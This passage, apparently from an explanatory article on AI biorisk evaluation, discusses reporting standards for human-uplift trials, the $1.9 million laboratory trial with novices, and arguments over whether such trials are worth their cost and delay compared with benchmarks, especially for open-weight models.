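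According to the appendix, researchers should disclose which models participants used, how much AI training they received, whether the safeguards were on, and what the team did to prevent cheating. Reviewers need all of this to rate a trial with GRADE, and developers' system cards often omit it. The appendix also describes hazards that outsiders might miss. For example, novices who share laboratory equipment can spoil one another's samples, so one person's mistake can look like several failures.

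Many interviewees considered purely written tasks a highly dubious substitute for a realistic threat, which supports rating Zhang and colleagues' policy claim down two levels. Under the main standard, developers should also state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they had committed to this in advance. In an invented example, an uplift of 30 percentage points for novices is one of five warning signs. GRADE reviewers need a threshold like this, and it is more credible when someone chose it before seeing the data.

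STREAM assesses how well a study is reported, so a developer that ran a trial with eight people and described it perfectly would do well on the standard, even though the evidence would be very weak.

### Whether the trials are worth the cost and delay

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues for more trials, partly because most forecasters had expected much more uplift than this one found. The trial also provided a baseline for how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 points, policymakers will have a better idea of what it means.

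Righetti thinks the obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such a study well, not cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to leading biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but he argues that this advantage shrinks when models beat most benchmarks within months.

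The objections to running trials are mostly about time. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and Active Site's team worked for more than a year. A benchmark can be repeated overnight, but a trial of a new model needs new participants. One of Paskov's interviewees described reviewers who asked why the team hadn't tried another model, as if that were easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead think the money is better spent on watching closely how people use AI than on estimating one number.

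Righetti accepts that companies can't run a trial for every release. He wants trials to run alongside releases, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks that companies use in between are still a good guide. He also suggests that a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. With two trials a year and Active Site's delay of about six months between the last session and the paper, the newest published result would always describe models that were 6 to 12 months old. The researchers could shorten the delay by releasing the main results before the full paper.

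One of Paskov's interviewees suggested a less expensive option. Companies often release products in phases, so researchers could compare people who got access early with people who got it later. If the company chose the order at random, this would be a randomized trial at little extra cost. It would work well for coding tools but poorly for biological weapons, since a company can't observe who succeeds at making one.

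The trial changed forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk only modestly, which seems reasonable because its one high-certainty finding was that mid-2025 AI gave these novices no very large gain. Benchmark testing could not have produced that finding, and benchmark scores had suggested the opposite, though critics can fairly say that $1.9 million is a lot for a result that was out of date within about a year. The better reason to repeat the trial is that it takes a series of results to show whether uplift is growing.

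The delay matters most when a company can't undo its decision. In his proposal, Righetti assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. He warns that safeguards take months to build, so developers should prepare them before a trial shows they are needed. Developers can't tighten safeguards this way on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A trial finished six months after release can't change who has the model, so the developer would have to run it beforehand or decide without it.
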